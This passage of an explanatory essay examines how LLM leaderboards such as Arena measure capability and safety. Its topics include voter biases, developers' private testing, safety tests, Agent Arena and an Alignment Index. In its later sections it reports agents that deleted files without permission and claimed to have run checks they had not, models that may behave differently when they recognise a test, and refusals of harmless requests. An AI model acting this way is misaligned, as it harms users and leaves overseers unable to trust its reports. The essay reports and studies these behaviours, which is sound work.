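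Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. If the differences are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other gains the equivalent of 43 rating points.

The correction changed several models' ranks substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

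The corrected ranking can also be misleading. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational and that longer answers may also be better. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step writes more and may be right more often. If it is, style control can underrate it. The correction estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting, which is useful to know but is different from which answer people prefer.

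Style control has been the default on Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), whose own voters also preferred longer and more formatted answers. Arena opened a leaderboard for search models in August 2025 and, late that month, made the ranking without style control its default because style had different effects there. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, but each extension corrects only for the features that someone has thought to measure.

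Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena found two further biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same developer as the model they had been talking to. When Arena started counting these votes on 12 May 2026, it added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit.

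The second bias, a preference for the same developer, is more serious for a ranking because it helps the companies whose models people already use most. A preference for the left side affects all models equally and acts like noise, as long as chance decides which model appears there.

### Factual errors and flattery

Accuracy is harder to measure than length or position. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Wu and Aji tested deliberately flawed answers in *Style Over Substance* and found that judges rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical.

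*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 responses from real conversations. Twelve made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented titles attributed to real authors. Two users chose the option with the most mistakes, while another, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up. The sample is too small to give a rate, but these cases suggest that what a voter notices depends on what the voter already knows.

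Wu's experiment raises a different doubt about human judgment. After participants chose between two answers, Wu sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. They did not object in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant praised a swapped answer as specific and accurate, although the answer called Lucifer a planet. This shows that people can readily justify a choice they did not make, not that their original choices were random. Arena's voters may also care more than paid participants do, since they ask their own questions.

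The evidence on flattery is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how far answers endorsed what the user had said. In 12,759 Arena comparisons, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer 28% of the time, less agreeable 20% of the time and equally agreeable otherwise. When the two differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time.

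Much of this is reasonable, because users are often right. The difference was 14 percentage points for valid factual claims, but 23 points for invalid claims about morality or relationships, where a good answer would have disagreed with the user. In Community Alignment, another dataset, with annotators from five countries, the difference for such invalid claims was slightly negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and depends on who is asked and how. Their comparison doesn't isolate flattery as a cause, since an agreeable answer may also be better in other ways.

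Replacing people with AI judges would not solve the problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), human annotators favoured sycophantic answers about 50% of the time, and AI evaluators about 75% to 85%.

### What votes measure well

Fixed tests avoid these biases, but they need an answer key, and their questions can leak into a model's training data. Arena's users submit new prompts every day. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest accounted for only 1%. Some prompts recur, so since July 2025 Arena has limited how many votes it keeps on the most repeated ones, which removes about 10% of all votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that voting is also blind, so a model's reputation cannot sway it.

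Many everyday requests have no correct answer. Most of the conversations in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* were about topics such as recipes, places to visit, feelings or moral questions. Even careful experts disagree about such answers, and Chiang and colleagues found that either answer could sometimes be defended as the better one. For these requests, a vote comes close to showing whether the person who asked was satisfied, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

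It still matters who is judging. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 comparisons from a rival leaderboard run by their company, Scale. They found that people's professions affected both what they asked and which models they preferred. A law firm choosing a model to draft contracts would learn more from a few hundred blind votes by its own lawyers, on its own documents, than from a small gap between models on a public leaderboard.

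## What does a leaderboard place show about capability or safety?

An Arena score estimates how often voters prefer a model's answers. It is some evidence of capability, because people tend to prefer answers that work, but developers also want a high place for the publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how some of them try to get one, through an audit of 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. Three of Boubdir's co-authors, Beyza Ermis, Marzieh Fadaee and Sara Hooker, co-wrote the paper, but Boubdir did not.

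Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which has a stake in the result because it enters its own models on Arena. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after Arena seemed to show their model Aya Expanse to voters less often than proprietary models. Cohere's interest matters little for the statistics, which anyone can check, but more for the claim that Arena favoured certain companies.

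### Publishing the best of several scores

Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under anonymous names, then published only the score of the version they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on Arena between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

This practice inflates scores even if every vote is honest. A measured score is the model's true strength plus sampling error, which in a single test is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. But the highest of several scores probably belongs to a version whose score was raised by error. A better rating formula doesn't help, because the developer chooses the version after the scores are calculated. The problem affects Bradley-Terry as much as Elo averaged over 10,000 permutations.

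Suppose a developer tests ten identical versions of a model, each with 1,000 votes against closely matched opponents. The standard error of each score is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring version will on average score 17 points above their true strength. With 27 versions, the excess is about 22 points, or about 13 if each version gets 3,000 votes.

The paper's simulated gains are larger. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points for ten versions, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20. The simulated versions varied in true strength, so both figures include real differences between them. If a developer tries ten different models and releases the best one, part of that model's higher score reflects real strength. Neither figure therefore measures how much private testing overstates the strength of the model people end up using.

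The researchers' test on the live site is easier to interpret. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is ordinary luck, but it was enough to place four other models between the copies. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, but that gap combines luck with any real difference between the versions.

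### Votes as training material

A developer that runs its model on its own servers also sees every prompt Arena sends it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the comparisons, while models from the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%.

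The researchers tested whether such data help by training a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. This is good evidence that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style questions without improving much elsewhere, but it does not show that any particular company trained its models this way.

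Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts and opponents, the same problem that arose with the two versions of GPT-4.

Private testing and unequal data would distort a ranking whether voters rewarded persuasiveness or usefulness, so they aren't evidence that voters reward one over the other. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) therefore goes too far when it draws on these findings to argue that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. Its doubt that votes on short exchanges reveal much about long tasks with serious consequences is better justified.

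### Arena's reply and its present rules

Arena disputed the paper when it came out, arguing that any developer could submit several versions, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also argued that fresh votes after release soon remove the effect of picking the best score. This second argument is correct for the part of the excess that is due to luck. If Arena pooled 1,000 lucky votes with 3,000 new ones, a 22-point excess would shrink to about 5. But an open invitation is only fair if every developer knows about it, and Singh and colleagues report that they learned of private testing only through their own enquiries.

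Fresh votes also cannot help if voters judged a different model from the one released. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, which put it second. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena changed its own policy. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena later tested it.

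Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, sets out the current rules:

- Every developer may test several versions of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, and may withdraw one early. Arena shares the results privately and then removes the model.
- If the developer later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.
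- A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks.
- Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

These rules deal with the Llama 4 problem and, over time, with lucky scores. They leave out the paper's two main demands, which were to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. A preliminary score still appears on the leaderboard at launch, when it attracts the most attention. Readers will get a better estimate of a new model's capability if they wait until the preliminary label is removed.

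### What carries over to safety

Boubdir's papers do not test safety rankings, so their lessons for safety have to be inferred from how rankings work in general. Three seem to apply. First, nearly equal scores do not show which model is safer. If one model fails 12 of 1,000 safety tests and another fails 15, the difference could easily be due to chance. Second, a safety score covers only the kinds of prompts tested, so a model that reliably refuses to write malware may still help with a scam. Third, changing how a safety test counts failures can move a model several places, just as changing the K-factor could reverse the order of two close models.

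Votes are also a weak measure of safety because the person who asked for something harmful judges the refusal, and the people a harmful answer would hurt have no vote. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Stefan Pasch analyzed nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons and found that answers that refused on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one about illegal activity. Part of the penalty is deserved, since models also refuse harmless requests, but a vote against a refusal doesn't show whether the refusal was justified.

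Rare failures hardly affect a preference score. A model might win 55% of its comparisons but give lethal medical advice once in 10,000 conversations. Even if every such answer lost its vote, the model's rating would fall by less than 0.05 points.

A dedicated safety test can look for such failures, but it needs many trials. If a model fails each trial with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model with no failures in 300 independent trials could therefore still fail about 1% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and a model that fails at that rate would fail about 100 times in a million daily conversations.

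The word "independent" matters, as Arena's first safety leaderboard for agents shows. Agents are models that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes the test, which Arena published on 3 December 2026. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox without internet access. Other AI models judged whether the agents had helped with the requests.

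On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Over five attempts, the MiniMax model complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If each run had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 95%. The model's refusals and failures are therefore concentrated in particular requests, so five runs of one request provide less information than one run each of five different requests.

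The results also depend heavily on how failure is defined. In 29.5% of cases, the model took some action before refusing. A test that checked only the final message would count those cases as safe. Arena describes the leaderboard as a preview and has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in this way.

### Agent Arena

Arena had already moved away from votes for ranking how well agents work. In June 2026 it opened Agent Arena, where people bring their own tasks, such as writing code or analysing files. Arena assigns each session a model at random and began with five signals:

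- whether the user finally marks the task as a success;
- whether the user's praise outnumbers complaints;
- whether the agent fixes a mistake after a correction (steerability);
- how many turns it needs to recover from an error on the command line;
- whether it tries to call a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena compares a model's average result with the average across all models, then averages these comparisons across the signals. In August 2026, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 at its "high" setting a net improvement of 12.19% and GPT 5.6 Sol at its "xhigh" setting 10.86%.

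Users are assigned models at random, so no model benefits from easier tasks or more generous users. The scores also do not assume transitivity, because they do not depend on chains of indirect comparisons between opponents. The signals come from longer pieces of work than most votes do, and whether a command failed does not depend on the user's taste. However, approval and praise still depend on the user, who may be pleased with a wrong or harmful result. Arena's visitors also still determine the mix of tasks. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, as Elo does with recent votes, but Arena has a reason to do so because the tasks and competing models keep changing.

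Scoring choices matter just as much here. On 30 September 2026 Arena redefined steerability, because the old score counted only what happened after a correction. Suppose one model makes two mistakes in 100 turns and fixes one, while another makes 20 and fixes 16. Under the old score, the second model won by 80% to 50%, although it left four mistakes unfixed and the first left only one. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge, so a model gets credit for being right the first time.

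On 12 October Arena replaced its signal for command-line errors. The old signal had likewise ignored sessions where nothing went wrong, and its rules had flagged some correct tests and empty searches as failures. An AI judge now decides what counts as a failure, and the score is the number of failures per command. Arena reported that many models' results had shifted, although the models had not changed.

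A further update on 18 November introduced an Agent Arena Index with revised signals. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Fable by 1,346 to 1,338. Most of Fable's lead must therefore come from the other signals, which are praise, steerability and command-line reliability. A team that cares only about task completion has little reason to prefer Fable on these figures, especially as its median task cost $33.11 and Sonnet's $8.38.

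### The Arena Alignment Index

None of the original Agent Arena signals measures whether an agent did something it should not have. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts such failures, including unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, where an agent presents unfinished work as done. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 real sessions and placed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Scores improved across model generations, but even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not.

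This removes the main objection to using votes to judge safety, since an agent gets no credit for a pleasing lie. The failures also happened in real work rather than a staged test. Models averaged about 3,300 sessions each. If a model with that many sessions had no failures of a given kind, that would rule out a rate above roughly one in 1,100, assuming the sessions were independent and the detector missed nothing.

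Detecting failures is the weak point of any such index. Suppose a model takes an unauthorised action in 0.1% of sessions, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 3,300 sessions it would flag about three real failures and raise 33 false alarms, so a ranking would mostly reflect how often each model set off false alarms. The index also covers only the situations that users create, so an agent can have a perfect record because nobody asked it to do anything dangerous.

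### Tests under pressure

Designed scenarios can test models in situations that rarely arise in ordinary use. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 such scenarios, covering 37 behaviours such as honesty, protecting privacy and accepting shutdown. Many scenarios last several turns, with a simulated user who pushes harder if the model starts to give way. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as a pass.

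Every model faces the same scenarios, so differences between users play no part, and nobody rewards a model for pleasing the person who asked. Close scores are as much of a problem as ever. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first with a pass rate of 90.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus second with 89.9%, a difference of about one scenario. Petrova and Burden themselves warn that neighbouring models in the middle of the table often differ by less than the measurement error. There, the order also depends on whether one ranks by pass rate, as they did, or by mean score:

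| Model | Pass rate | Place by pass rate | Mean score | Place by mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.9% | 7 | 3.82 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 66.7% | 8 | 3.72 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6% | 9 | 3.81 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.9% | 10 | 3.80 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.6% | 11 | 3.77 | 10 |

An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness, which covers attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models.

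The study gives the most direct evidence on whether a capable model is also a safe one. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others, and this general tendency correlated at 0.72 with a separate index of capability across 19 models, so capability accounts for about half of the variation. A high place on a capability leaderboard is some reason to expect better behaviour on a test like this, but there could be many exceptions. The link may exist because the richest companies spend more on both capability and safety.

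To check the AI judge, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human scores, and 84% of the scores were within one point. But the judge and the human majority rarely picked the same specific faults, so the judge is more trustworthy for an overall score than for explaining what went wrong.

The judge that ranked two Claude models at the top is also a Claude model. Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Petrova and Burden checked their own data for this favouritism and report that it was negligible, which is reassuring, but the check relied on a small validation set. They also published all the scenarios, so there is a growing risk that future models will be trained on them, and a good score would then show familiarity with the test.

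A ranking that counts only refusals has the opposite fault to voting, because a model that refuses everything would come first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals.

Developers can observe behaviour that an outside leaderboard cannot measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. One reason not to rely on fixed tests alone is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in real use. Monitoring real use avoids this problem, but it detects a failure only after it has happened.
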